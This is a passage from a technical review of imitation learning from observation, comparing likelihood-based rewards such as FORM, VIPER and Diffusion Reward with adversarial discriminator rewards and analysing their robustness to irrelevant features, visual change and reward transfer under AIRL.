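| 8 | 100 | 80.5% | 39% | 240 |
| 8 | 10 | 98.0% | 3.9% | 58 |
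| 16 | 1,000 | 99.2% | 1.5% | 7,500 |
| 16 | 100 | 99.9% | 0.15% | 1,100 |
| 16 | 10 | 99.99% | 0.015% | 140 |

With N = 8, only 256 patterns exist, so a pool of 1,000 must contain repeats, and the noise can reveal little about who produced an observation.

With N = 16, the noise identifies the expert almost perfectly at every pool size. If only separability mattered, a pool of 1,000 patterns should do at least as much damage as the pool of 10 with N = 8, where the penalised GAIfO's performance had already dropped. But Jaegle and colleagues point to the decline at M = 100, which suggests that the discriminator performed better with 1,000. Going from 1,000 patterns to 100 raises the classifier's accuracy by less than one percentage point but cuts the amount to memorise by a factor of seven.

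Small pools are also easier to recognise by simple rules. In a random pool of 10 patterns, the share of ones in a given position typically differs from a half by about 0.16, so a few positions give a useful clue. With 1,000 patterns, the typical difference is only 0.016.

Ease of memorisation doesn't fully explain the damage either. A pool of 100 patterns with N = 16 is much harder to memorise than a pool of 10 with N = 8, yet it did more damage. One likely reason is that only 0.15 per cent of the imitator's episodes carry a pool pattern, against 3.9 per cent with the smaller pool, so far fewer would escape a strongly negative offset. The damage seems to depend both on how well the noise separates the data and on how easily the discriminator can learn to use it.

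### Why FORM may cope with 10 patterns

When a feature stays constant within each demonstration, an effect model can predict it by copying its value from the last observation. But training on the demonstrations favours copying only if that value differs between them (see the previous section).

With 10 random patterns (M = 10), the chance that a given digit has the same value in all of them is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 512, so nearly every digit varies. Copying is then a simple rule that fits all the patterns. With a single pattern, no digit varies. This would explain why Jaegle and colleagues claim stability only down to M = 10, although they tested M = 1.

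The Walker Run example supports this account. FORM's predictions were imperfect but changed little when the imitator had a pattern the expert never had, as expected of a model that has mostly learned to copy. The remaining errors may do little harm if their size is roughly constant.

### What else differed between FORM and GAIfO

The comparison shows that one complete system was more robust than another. It can't show which part was responsible, because at least five things changed at once:

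- **Conditioning.** FORM scores an observation given the previous one, while GAIfO scores an observation by itself.
- **Training schedule.** FORM's model of the expert trains for 2 million steps in advance and then stays frozen. GAIfO's discriminator keeps changing.
- **Regularisation.** FORM's effect models and GAIfO's discriminator used different regularisers.
- **Input scaling.** FORM rescales every input to a similar mean and spread. The paper's main text and its appendix disagree about whether GAIfO did the same.
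- **Reward formula.** FORM's reward is a difference of logarithms, while GAIfO's flattens out when the discriminator is confident that it sees the imitator.

Some of these can matter a great deal even without noise. On Humanoid Run, FORM scored 266 when its models trained to predict only one step ahead, and 616 when they predicted up to five. Scaling can matter too. In Cheetah Run, forward speed has the largest values of any input and is almost the same as the true reward. Without rescaling, an imitator could score well by matching the expert's speed and ignoring the rest of its behaviour.

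Jaegle and colleagues partly controlled for conditioning by giving GAIfO's discriminator two successive observations, the same information that FORM uses for its one-step reward. Without a penalty, this caused severe overfitting on some tasks, and the score on Quadruped Run fell from 953 to 168. With a penalty, two observations did better than one on six tasks and worse on seven. But this test had no added noise, and the noise experiments used single observations.

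The noise experiment meets the assumptions of the earlier derivation almost exactly, so GAIfO's poor performance there should come from its flattened reward, a poorly estimated task term, or both. Running GAIfO with the log ratio itself as the reward would show how much of the gap between GAIfO and FORM is due to flattening. If most of the gap disappeared, a discriminator with a different output formula might be nearly as robust as FORM.

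### Partial controls from later work

*Diffusion Imitation from Observation* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing the design choices separately. Its method, DIFO, uses a diffusion model to predict the next state from the current state and a label, "expert" or "agent". DIFO trains the model mainly as a classifier, but also to denoise expert data. The paper compares DIFO with two variants on eight tasks. One variant treats both states as a single input instead of conditioning on the current state. The other freezes a model trained only on expert data and rewards the agent for low prediction error.

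The full method matched or beat all the others. The unconditioned variant did about as well as ordinary adversarial methods but was unstable across tasks. This suggests that conditioning helps, although the variant also lacks the denoising loss. In a separate test on two tasks, removing that loss lowered performance only slightly. However, conditioning does not have the same effect here as in FORM, because DIFO is trained as a classifier on pairs of states, so its ideal output still contains the term that FORM leaves out.

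The frozen variant learned poorly on every task except closing a drawer. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the policy finding states that the model predicts well but that look nothing like the expert's. FORM is partly protected from this failure because it subtracts the imitator's own log-probability. Both models easily predict an arm that stands still, so it gets no reward for predictability alone. The frozen variant's failure is therefore a reason to be cautious about rewards based only on the expert's model, but it is weaker evidence about FORM.

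Frozen models sometimes succeed. The reward in *IL-flOw* (Chang, Gamboa Higuera and colleagues, 2022) consists of the expert's log-probability for the next state and a bonus for varied actions. A normalising flow, a network that computes exact probabilities, estimates the log-probability, and noise added to the training data smooths the result. With 40 demonstrations, the simulated walker reached a return of 4,203, compared with 1,828 for the best of four other inverse reinforcement learning methods. But in this Gym task, episodes end when the walker falls. Log-probabilities of continuous data can be large and positive, so part of the score may come from a reward for staying upright.

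Boborzi, Straehle and colleagues (2022) appear to have produced the only independent re-implementation of FORM, as a baseline in *Imitation Learning by State-Only Distribution Matching*. No official code was available, so they built FORM from their own components and tested it on five simulated robots with 1 to 10 demonstrations. They chose the best policy from each run without using the true reward, as a real user would have to. Under this rule, FORM gave steadier results than the rival methods OPOLO and f-IRL, whose performance varied widely. With only one or two demonstrations, though, its returns were generally lower.

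Boborzi and colleagues also provide evidence on two parts of FORM. Their method is closely related to FORM but replaces the imitator's effect model with the policy and two models of the environment. When they removed these and kept only the expert's log-probability, performance fell sharply unless there were many demonstrations. They also found that, for the cheetah robot with one demonstration, the expert model's average log-probability on new expert trajectories was minus infinity without added noise and about 46 with noise that decreased during training. Jaegle and colleagues had suspected that an unregularised model would break down in this way on unfamiliar transitions, and here it did so even on data from the same expert.

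Boborzi and colleagues repeat FORM's argument for robustness but do not test it with irrelevant features, and neither do Huang and colleagues or Chang and colleagues. The evidence for FORM's result under noise therefore still comes from the original paper, which used three seeds per setting and one kind of distractor.

### Generative parts inside an adversarial method

Two other methods use models that reconstruct or predict the whole input, but keep adversarial training. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Auto-Encoding Adversarial Imitation Learning*, replace the discriminator with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. The reward is

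1 / (1 + reconstruction error).

Their argument resembles the one for FORM. A discriminator can rely on one small difference, such as a cart moving at 1.9 instead of the expert's 2.0, but an autoencoder has to reconstruct every part of the input. They report that their method is much more robust to noisy demonstrations.

Noisy demonstrations, however, are a different problem from an irrelevant feature that separates expert from imitator. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct expert data well and imitator data badly. If the imitator's gripper differs in colour from the expert's, the autoencoder can easily meet the second goal by failing to reconstruct that colour. The reward also flattens as the reconstruction error grows, so it has the same weakness as GAIL's reward when the two data sets are easy to separate.

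*SeMAIL* (2023) addresses irrelevant features more directly. Its model of the environment divides each observation into a task-relevant part and an irrelevant part, which together must reproduce the original. The discriminator and the policy receive only the relevant part. The method came close to expert performance on various visual tasks, and some tests used backgrounds that differed from those in the demonstrations. This is some evidence that a discriminator can be robust if another part of the system removes the irrelevant features first.

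### The same contrast in ordinary classification

A similar comparison outside imitation learning gives some support to one explanation of FORM's advantage. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) compares two ways of labelling images and text. A discriminative classifier learns the probability of each label given the input. A generative classifier learns the probability of the input given each label, then applies Bayes' rule. With perfect models, both would give the same answer, so any difference comes from how they learn.

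The experiments used five benchmarks in which a misleading feature tends to accompany the label in the training data. In one, the background of a photograph usually matches the type of bird. On the group of images where the background misleads most, a standard classifier was right 32 per cent of the time and the generative classifier 79 per cent. The generative classifier also did best under shift on the other four benchmarks, but it led the strongest discriminative method by as little as half a percentage point. On online comments, it was 8 percentage points more accurate than the standard classifier in the worst group but 11 points less accurate on ordinary test data.

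Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to the weak training signal that discriminative classifiers receive, the same problem that hampers a GAIL discriminator. Once a discriminative classifier can label most examples by their background, further training teaches it little about the bird, whereas a generative model has to learn about both. The two kinds of classifier also used different network architectures, which could account for some of the difference.

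It also leaves out the hardest case for imitation, where the irrelevant feature always predicts the label. In the bird photographs, the background sometimes doesn't match the bird, so a classifier can learn that the bird is the more reliable clue. With the recoloured gripper there are no such exceptions, so a generative classifier would rely on its colour too, and a reward computed from the classifier's output would need some other protection.

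## Do likelihood rewards still work with images, other robots and unseen tasks?

Jaegle and colleagues tested FORM on observations made up of fewer than a hundred numbers. A small colour image contains more than 12,000 numbers, most of which describe the background. A likelihood reward for images therefore has to score far more irrelevant detail, and errors in scoring that detail can outweigh the part of the score that is relevant to the task.

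### VIPER: a video model as the reward

Escontrela and colleagues call their method VIPER (Video Prediction Rewards). Its reward is

r = log p(next frame | recent frames) + β × exploration bonus.

They compute the first part with their frozen model of the expert's videos, in three steps:

1. An encoder turns each 64 × 64 image into a grid of 64 or 256 codes from a vocabulary of 1,024. Each code roughly describes one patch of the image.
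2. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, gives a probability for each code in the agent's new frame, based on the earlier frames and the codes before it.
3. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to the first part of the reward.

The exploration bonus rewards the agent for reaching situations that are new to it. One version trains ten small networks to predict what happens next and gives a larger bonus where their predictions disagree. Without a bonus, the agent's behaviour collapsed. Weighting the bonus equally with the likelihood (β = 1) improved performance.

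The VIPER experiments covered 28 tasks: 15 from the Control Suite, 7 Atari games and 6 from RLBench, in which a simulated arm handles objects on a table. VIPER's agents saw only images and received no task reward. They came close to the expert on the Control Suite, and on Atari they came close to an agent trained with the true reward. On RLBench, where the true reward arrives only after a long sequence of correct actions, they beat the agent trained with it.

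VIPER also beat AMP, the discriminator-based method used as the baseline for NEAR. Escontrela and colleagues stopped the AMP runs on the Control Suite early because AMP was performing poorly. It did much worse when its discriminator received expert videos of every task instead of just the current one. Escontrela and colleagues suggest that the discriminator then classified every frame of the current task as the agent's.

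The log ratio shows why this could happen. Suppose the expert data cover 15 tasks equally and no two tasks look alike. Frames of the current task make up one fifteenth of the expert's data but all of the agent's. Even for a perfect imitator, the ideal discriminator then outputs 1/16, and GAIL's reward is about 0.06 instead of 0.69. VIPER's video model avoids this offset because it is given a task label. A discriminator given the same label would avoid it too, so the multi-task result is weak evidence that likelihoods themselves make better rewards.

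### A known arm on a known task, in a new pairing

Escontrela and colleagues also trained one video model on demonstrations from two robot arms, with 23 tasks on a Sawyer arm and 30 on a Franka arm. The arms had 20 tasks in common, so 13 pairings of arm and task were missing from the training data, 10 for the Sawyer and 3 for the Franka.

One test used the Franka arm on a saucepan task that the arm had not demonstrated. From a single starting image, the model generated plausible video of the arm doing the task. It also gave expert videos of this arm and task a higher likelihood than videos of random movement, and an agent trained on the resulting reward learned the task.

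A discriminator trained in the usual way could not be used here, because it needs expert data for the pairing. But the result is a training curve for only one of the 13 pairings, and the video model had already been trained on the arm and the task separately. Recombining them is easier than predicting how an unfamiliar robot moves.

### The scoreboard and the motionless arm

Two of VIPER's failures concern irrelevant features. The first occurred in the Atari game *Pong*, a simple form of table tennis with the score at the top of the screen. The opponent never scores in the expert's videos, and during training the agent tended to behave erratically as soon as the opponent won a point. Policies were generally more stable when Escontrela and colleagues masked the scoreboard before training the video model.

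VIPER has the same problem with the scoreboard that FORM has with a table that is brown in every demonstration. The opponent's score was zero in every expert frame, so the video model could predict it without learning to copy it from one frame to the next. Escontrela and colleagues describe the resulting reward as noisier, so the error evidently did more than subtract a constant from the reward.

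Masking the scoreboard solves the problem, but someone must first recognise that the score is irrelevant to returning the next ball. TRAIL's constraining sets use examples to provide the same kind of information about what is irrelevant to the task.

The second failure appeared on RLBench. At the full frame rate, the video model gave high likelihoods to motionless videos, and the trained arms rarely touched anything. Escontrela and colleagues suspect that the robot's rapid control steps and slow start left almost no movement between neighbouring frames of the demonstrations. They fixed this by using only every fourth frame.

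Standing still can earn a higher reward than moving, even when the expert usually moves. Suppose, for example, that the expert's next frame is unchanged 30 per cent of the time, and otherwise is one of 20 frames that each show a slightly different movement and each have a probability of 3.5 per cent. Standing still then earns log 0.3, or −1.2, while any of the expert's movements earns log 0.035, or −3.4.

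Giving the model a longer history can help, because an arm that has been still for a while is less typical of the demonstrations. On the Control Suite, adding earlier frames improved performance, with diminishing returns. Escontrela and colleagues also tried a deterministic model that predicts image features, and rewarded agents when its prediction errors were small. These agents often settled into a stationary pose.

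### The likeliest behaviour can be one the expert never shows

The example of the motionless arm is one case of a general problem, which Escontrela and colleagues illustrate with a biased coin. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time and someone flips it 1,000 times. A typical sequence has about 600 heads, but the single most probable sequence is all heads. Measured in nats, the unit of log-probability with natural logarithms, the two scores are

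1,000 × log 0.6 = −511 for all heads, and

600 × log 0.6 + 400 × log 0.4 = −673 for a typical sequence.

The all-heads sequence therefore scores 162 nats better than a typical sequence, although in practice it never occurs by chance. Random flips produce typical sequences because there are so many of them. An agent that controlled the coin and maximised the sequence's likelihood would produce only heads.

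FORM's second term prevents this, as it did with the two routes round the green block. The term averages +673 for an agent that matches the coin, which exactly cancels the first term, and adds nothing for an agent that always produces heads.

VIPER starts from the same KL divergence but replaces that second term with an exploration bonus. Unlike that term, the bonus rewards novelty, so it fades as the agent becomes familiar with both heads and tails. The agent then again earns the highest likelihood reward by always choosing heads. The bonus can help the agent discover what the expert does, but it gives no lasting incentive to match the expert's proportions.

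Without the second term, the reward also has no correction for randomness in the environment. Escontrela and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may prefer states in which the video model is least uncertain. If the red block wobbles unpredictably whenever the gripper touches it, the agent can get a higher reward by leaving it alone.

### Generative models can prefer foreign images

A frozen model of the expert would be safer if it reliably gave unfamiliar images a low probability. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that generative models can fail badly at this. They trained one called Glow on small photographs of animals and vehicles (the CIFAR-10 dataset), then used it to score photographs of house numbers.

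A model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 bits per dimension on unseen CIFAR-10 photographs and 2.39 on images of house numbers, where a lower number means a more probable image. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the house numbers scored about 3,300 bits lower per image. A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise assigned higher likelihood to handwritten digits. The effect appeared in three kinds of generative model, but a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10.

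The clothing model gives handwritten digits high likelihoods partly because they have a lot of black background, which is easy to predict. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that an image's likelihood under this model had a correlation of 0.85 with its share of black background pixels. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) reports more generally that simple images get the highest likelihoods and complex ones the lowest.

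Ren and colleagues corrected for the background with a second generative model. They trained it on copies of the same images with randomly altered pixels, which destroy the objects but keep the general statistics. The score is then

log p(image | original model) − log p(image | background model).

With plain likelihood, a randomly chosen clothing image scored higher than a randomly chosen digit 9 per cent of the time, where chance would be 50 per cent. Using the difference between the two models' scores raised this to 99 per cent. The correction helped much less on fragments of bacterial DNA, raising the equivalent figure from 63 to 76 per cent.

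FORM does something similar when it subtracts the imitator's log-probability. Both models learn the background, so it largely cancels. Ren and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell the original images from the altered ones. In theory its log-odds estimate the same ratio, but it scored only 46 per cent on the clothing test. The classifier and the generative models had different architectures, which may account for some of the difference, but the result is consistent with the evidence that a ratio of two generative models can generalise differently from a discriminator.

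A more accurate generative model would not necessarily remove the problem. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues attribute it to the gap between where a model's density is highest and where its typical samples lie. The coin example shows this gap even though its model is exact. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) cites two 2021 studies as having established that the paradox can occur even with a perfect model of the training data.

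*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports an experiment in which making a simple generative model steadily worse made it steadily better at detecting images from outside its training distribution. A modern diffusion transformer could fail catastrophically at detection. The paper concludes that the probability of an image under the training distribution is a different quantity from the probability that it came from another distribution.

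The choice of representation may also matter. In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) prove that likelihood is the optimal detector if out-of-distribution data are uniformly distributed. To test whether the failures seen in practice come from modelling raw pixels, they fitted a diffusion model to an image classifier's features instead. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still lists the paradox as a limitation of likelihood scores.

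These results concern single images, whereas VIPER's reward is conditional on earlier frames, so most of a static background cannot favour one behaviour over another. Changes in the background can still affect the reward. Suppose a passing shadow alters 30 of a frame's 256 codes and lowers the log-likelihood of each by one nat, while dropping the red block alters 6 codes and lowers the log-likelihood of each by three nats. The shadow then reduces the reward by 30, while dropping the block reduces it by only 18.

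### Diffusion Reward: scoring the model's uncertainty

*Diffusion Reward* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tested VIPER's reward on expert videos that the video model had not seen. The reward was clearly lower than on the training videos, although the behaviour in both sets was equally good. The TRAIL paper reported the same problem in a discriminator, but VIPER's video model is not trained to separate expert from imitator, so such training cannot explain the drop here. The model had learned from only 20 videos per task on the seven tasks in this test, so it had probably memorised some of those videos.

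Their alternative ignores what the agent does next and scores how varied the model's predictions are. A video diffusion model receives the last two frames, starts from random codes and turns them into a possible next frame in 10 steps. The reward is the negative entropy of these predictions,

r = Σ p(next | recent) log p(next | recent),

where the sum runs over all possible next frames. It is zero if the model is certain what comes next and falls as the possibilities multiply. Huang and colleagues cannot compute the entropy exactly, so they estimate a bound on it from a single generated frame. They then rescale the result by its mean and spread on the expert videos.

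The entropy reward assumes that predictions vary less after a history like the expert's than after an unfamiliar one. In tests, predictions varied least after expert behaviour and more as random actions were mixed in. On expert videos outside the training set, the reward stayed near its level on the training videos.

This robustness makes the reward less precise. Where the demonstrator goes left of the green block in 70 per cent of cases and right in 30 per cent, the entropy of the choice is 0.61, so the reward is −0.61 even if the agent does exactly what the expert would. A wrong turn lowers the reward only later, if the frames that follow make the predictions more uncertain. The reward still depends on the network being uncertain about unfamiliar images, which training does not guarantee. On tasks with a simulated hand, the diffusion model gave partly random behaviour higher rewards than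 VIPER's type of video model did.

Huang and colleagues trained policies on seven tasks from Meta-World, in which a robot arm handles objects such as levers and mugs, and three from Adroit, which uses a many-jointed hand. Their method beat the best alternative by 38 per cent on Meta-World and 35 per cent on Adroit. Every method also received the sparse task reward, which signals success, and theirs included a bonus for novelty. When they removed the task reward on two Adroit tasks, performance fell sharply, though less on opening a door than on hammering a nail. These experiments therefore show that the learned reward speeds up exploration, but not that it can replace the task reward.

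The entropy reward's advantage over likelihood may also come partly from variation in the reward that is unrelated to recognising expert behaviour. Estimating the entropy from one random sample makes the reward random. When Huang and colleagues removed that randomness, performance fell to about the level of a diffusion model with a likelihood reward. They conclude that the noise helps the agent to explore.

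### Unseen tasks

Huang and colleagues then applied the frozen reward to 15 Meta-World tasks that were absent from its training videos. It still ranked trajectories roughly by quality, but the reward differences between them were smaller than on familiar tasks. When used to train policies on five of these tasks, it clearly beat VIPER, the task reward alone and a pure novelty bonus. On three more tasks, it beat VIPER in most cases.

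The new tasks use the same arm in the same simulated world, and the agent again received each task's success signal. A reward that only steers the gripper towards objects could help a good deal under these conditions, because the success signal guides learning once the agent has solved the task by chance.

The main comparison leaves out AMP because its discriminator normally trains on expert data from the task it will reward. In a separate test, Huang and colleagues trained AMP's discriminator on closing a door, froze it and used it to reward opening a drawer. It did surprisingly well, though not as well as Diffusion Reward, and they suggest it had learned to recognise reaching for an object. One pair of tasks isn't conclusive, but it shows that a frozen discriminator can sometimes transfer and that reaching may account for part of every method's success here.

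### Why does VIPER beat AMP in one paper and lose in another?

VIPER clearly beats AMP in the experiments of Escontrela and colleagues, but falls behind both AMP and a pure novelty bonus in those of Huang and colleagues. Two later papers tested VIPER as a baseline, and their results help narrow down the reasons. *TeViR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) used Meta-World, while *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model* (Yang, Zu and colleagues, 2026) used the Control Suite with agents of a different colour from the expert. In the table, the algorithm DreamerV3 learns a model of its environment and plans with it, while DrQ and its successor DrQ-v2 learn directly from images.

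| Test by | Tasks | Algorithm | Task reward | VIPER's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escontrela and colleagues | Control Suite, Atari, RLBench | DreamerV3, DrQ | None | Ahead of AMP |
| Huang and colleagues | Meta-World, Adroit | DrQ-v2 | Sparse | Behind AMP |
| Chen and colleagues | Meta-World | DrQ-v2 | None | Failed on most of 8 tasks |
| Yang and colleagues | Control Suite, new colour | DreamerV3 | None | Fairly good, adversarial methods poor |

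Huang and colleagues blame the scale of the log-likelihood, which varies a lot between tasks and can outweigh the novelty bonus. This is plausible. If the reward sums log-probabilities over 64 codes, a change of 0.1 in the average per code changes the reward by 6.4, while solving the task adds 1. A version of VIPER with rescaled rewards did better, especially on pushing a coffee mug and turning a pen, but still trailed Diffusion Reward, so scale is only part of the explanation.

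The sparse task reward could also reverse the ranking. When an overconfident discriminator gives a flat reward, an agent without a task reward has almost nothing to learn from, but an agent with one can still learn from the task reward alone. A misleading log-likelihood still varies, so it can outweigh the task reward. This would favour VIPER in the first paper and AMP in the second.

That can't be the full explanation, because VIPER also failed on most Meta-World tasks when Chen and colleagues gave it no task reward to override. The results in the table suggest that the tasks and the training set-up matter. VIPER does well on the Control Suite in two independent studies and badly on Meta-World in two others. The reinforcement-learning algorithm alone is unlikely to be the cause, since DrQ also worked with VIPER on the Control Suite. Escontrela and colleagues also had to lower the frame rate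 for robot-arm manipulation to get any movement. VIPER succeeded on RLBench after that adjustment, so it can handle manipulation if the training is set up carefully.

Tuning probably matters too. Each team had more reason to tune its own method well than its rivals', and AMP, which was stopped early in the first paper, might have improved with more training. No study has compared both methods on both sets of tasks with equal effort on each, so neither ranking shows that likelihood rewards generally beat discriminators on images, or the reverse.

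### From likelihood to generated goals

The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) lists likelihood, conditional entropy and a vision-language model's judgement of generated frames as ways to obtain a reward from a video model. Some recent methods use neither likelihood nor conditional entropy and instead compare the agent with a video of the finished task.

Chen and colleagues argue that likelihood rewards cover only the next step, so they reduce uncertainty without guiding the agent towards a distant goal. Their method, TeViR, gives a text-to-video model the first camera image and a description such as "Close a door." The model generates eight frames, and the agent earns reward as its own camera images come to resemble them in order. Each frame counts only once the agent has come close to the previous one. An arm that stands still is predictable, but it gains nothing because it makes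 no progress through the frames.

Without any task reward, TeViR did well on all eight Meta-World tasks in that comparison, whereas VIPER and Diffusion Reward failed on most. The agent trained with Diffusion Reward learned to close a door, then lost the skill. The comparison somewhat favours TeViR, because it used a similarity threshold and weights for three camera views that were set separately for each task.

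They also tested it with faulty goal videos. When one frame in eight was irrelevant or out of order, the success rate fell from 100 to 87 per cent on pressing a handle and from 97 to 57 per cent on closing a window. With two faulty frames in eight, the rates fell to 27 and 33 per cent respectively. The agent's camera images were unchanged, so these tests measure tolerance of a bad video model rather than of a changed scene.

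In *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested their method, GenReward, on a version of the Control Suite with varying backgrounds. GenReward adapts a large pretrained video model that generates goal videos. It rewards the agent for resembling the video as a whole and for actions likely to lead to one selected frame. Every agent in the test could also learn from the environment's own reward. The table shows average returns.

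| Task | Environment's reward only | Diffusion Reward | GenReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk | 640 | 28 | 782 |
| Hopper Stand | 646 | 776 | 821 |

Adding Diffusion Reward to the environment's reward helped on Hopper Stand, but on Walker Walk it did far worse than the environment's reward alone. Its usefulness under visual change is therefore hard to predict, and a learned reward can ruin training even when a good task reward is available. GenReward scored highest on both tasks, but its margin over the environment's reward alone is less certain, because the spread was about 100 points or more for GenReward on both tasks and 161 for the environment's reward alone on Hopper Stand.

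### A new colour and a new body

Yang and colleagues keep the likelihood reward and change the images. Their method, XIPER, first translates the agent's frames into the expert's visual style and then scores them with a VIPER-type model:

r = log p(translated next frame | translated recent frames) + exploration bonus.

The translator was trained on random behaviour recorded in both settings, with 50 episodes per task in each. TRAIL can use the same kind of data for its constraining sets. A translator trained instead to turn the agent's frames into expert videos might learn to make poor behaviour look good.

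In eight tasks the expert's body was orange and the agent's was grey. Plain VIPER still performed reasonably well, even though it had never seen a grey body. This fits the earlier analysis, in which a roughly constant penalty for an unfamiliar feature leaves the best behaviour unchanged when episodes have a fixed length. In three other tasks the agent had a thicker body, which changed its dynamics as well as its appearance, and VIPER's performance collapsed. The penalty for a difference in shape is probably not constant but larger in some poses than in others.

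Two adversarial methods did poorly in both sets of tasks, although both were designed to handle visual differences. One translated the expert's videos into the agent's style, and the other trained its discriminator to ignore which setting an image came from. Both used the same reinforcement learning algorithm as XIPER, so a weak algorithm can't explain the result. If translation leaves a trace on every expert image, a discriminator could easily use it to tell expert from agent. The same trace would affect XIPER less if it lowered the reward from its frozen model by about the same amount at every step.

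Yang and colleagues report that XIPER beat all the other methods on 9 of 12 tasks, although the two sets of tasks they describe contain only 11. XIPER depends heavily on the translator's quality. A mediocre translator worked as well as a good one on some running tasks, but even a slightly worse translator made the agent fail completely when the task was balancing a pole. The pole's angle may differ by only a few pixels between success and failure, and a translator can easily blur a difference that small.

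They also trained XIPER on simulated videos of an arm reaching for a target and used it to score recordings of a real arm. The translator removed cables and other hardware missing from the simulation, and the learned reward rose and fell with the true reward. They did not train a policy on the real arm, so it is unclear whether an agent trained with this reward would find movements that score well only because the translator renders them incorrectly.

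## Does a reward learned in one environment hold in another?

A learned reward can fail under a reuse shift, when someone optimises it again on a different robot or in a different room. This can happen even after perfect imitation, because unlimited demonstrations still don't determine the reward.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Take a reward r and add a term that depends on the current state s and the next state s′:

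r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ is any function that gives each state a number. This change is called potential shaping. Over an episode, each +γΦ(s′) cancels the −Φ(s) of the following step, and only −Φ of the starting state remains. The policy has no influence on where it starts, so its best behaviour stays the same. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a 1999 proof by Ng and colleagues that no other change is sure to preserve the best policy when the dynamics are unknown.

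Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out how much remains open. They assume that the expert maximises its reward plus a bonus for randomness with weight λ, the usual maximum-entropy model. For any function v of the state, exactly one reward makes the observed policy π optimal and v its long-term value:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

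A task with 16 states and 4 actions has 64 reward values. The expert's policy supplies only 48 independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state add up to one. This leaves 16 degrees of freedom in the reward undetermined, however many demonstrations the expert gives.

### Swapping two actions

Suppose an agent has two actions in its starting state. In training, "right" leads to the goal and "left" to a dead end, and the episode ends one step later. The true reward is 1 for being in the goal and 0 otherwise, and rewards are not discounted.

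Let Φ be 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. Shaping then moves the reward from being in the goal to the step that reaches it. In training, only "right" reaches the goal, so a model that scores state-action pairs can represent the shaped reward as 1 for "right" and 0 for "left". The table shows the returns when the two actions swap effects after training.

| Learned reward | Training: right | Training: left | After swap: right | After swap: left |
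|---|---|---|---|---|
| On state-action pairs | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| On states alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both rewards fit the training environment perfectly, but after the swap the first one leads the agent to the dead end. Fu and colleagues give a similar example in which the agent moves in a loop, so the wrong choice brings it endless penalties.

The shaping term causes harm because it depends on the action. If it depended on the actual next state instead, it would reward "left" after the swap and remain harmless. Fu and colleagues state that only a reward that depends on the state alone can hold under every change of dynamics, but their proof rules out only rewards that depend on the action.

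### How AIRL separates the reward from the shaping

AIRL, the method of Fu and colleagues, gives its discriminator a fixed structure:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)), where f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

Here π is the imitator's current policy, which the algorithm can evaluate directly, so the discriminator only has to learn g and h. The log ratio from this discriminator is f − log π(a | s), so the policy trains on f plus a bonus for randomness.

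Once the imitator matches the expert, the best D is 0.5 everywhere, which means that exp(f) equals the expert's action probability. For a maximum-entropy expert with λ = 1 and deterministic dynamics, the logarithm of that probability is

r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s),

where V is the long-term value of a state. This has the same form as f, so g can settle on the true reward r and h on V. The user then keeps g and discards h, because V belongs to the training environment.

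Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward up to a constant under these conditions:

- The true reward depends on the state alone.
- Each action has a single, certain outcome in each state.
- The dynamics link all the states. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and links carry over from pair to pair.
- Training reaches the best possible f.

An arm that can get from any state to any other, and can also stay still for a step, meets the third condition.

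The second condition is essential. Consider two states, 0 and 1, where the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. These dynamics link the states, but the expert behaves identically under every reward on states, so its demonstrations can't show which state it prefers. This example contradicts a related theorem by Fu and colleagues that allows chance in the dynamics. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also describes cases where the linking condition holds but AIRL doesn't recover the reward.

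Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a different condition. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the expert's policy, and I the identity matrix. They require

rank(P − I) = number of states − 1,

and show that large random matrices meet it with high probability. They conclude that poor transfer comes from variance in reinforcement learning rather than from AIRL itself. But the two-state example meets this condition too, so the condition can't guarantee recovery. Their practical advice doesn't depend on the theorem. It is to learn the reward with an algorithm that uses only fresh experience, then train the new policy with one that reuses old experience. Zhang and colleagues report that this improves transfer significantly.

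### AIRL's transfer tests

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL in small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions. AIRL recovered the true reward when the learned reward depended only on the state, and a policy trained on that reward was optimal under new random dynamics. When the learned reward depended on both state and action, the new policy did only slightly better than random.

The next tests used two simulated tasks with continuous movement. In the first, a point has to reach a goal in a maze, and a wall moves between training and testing, blocking the old route. In the second, a four-legged ant robot learns to run and is then tested with its two front legs shrunk and disabled. The table shows average scores over five runs, where higher is better.

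| Method | Maze with moved wall | Ant with disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, reward on states | −8.8 | 130 |
| AIRL, reward on state-action pairs | −31.2 | −41 |
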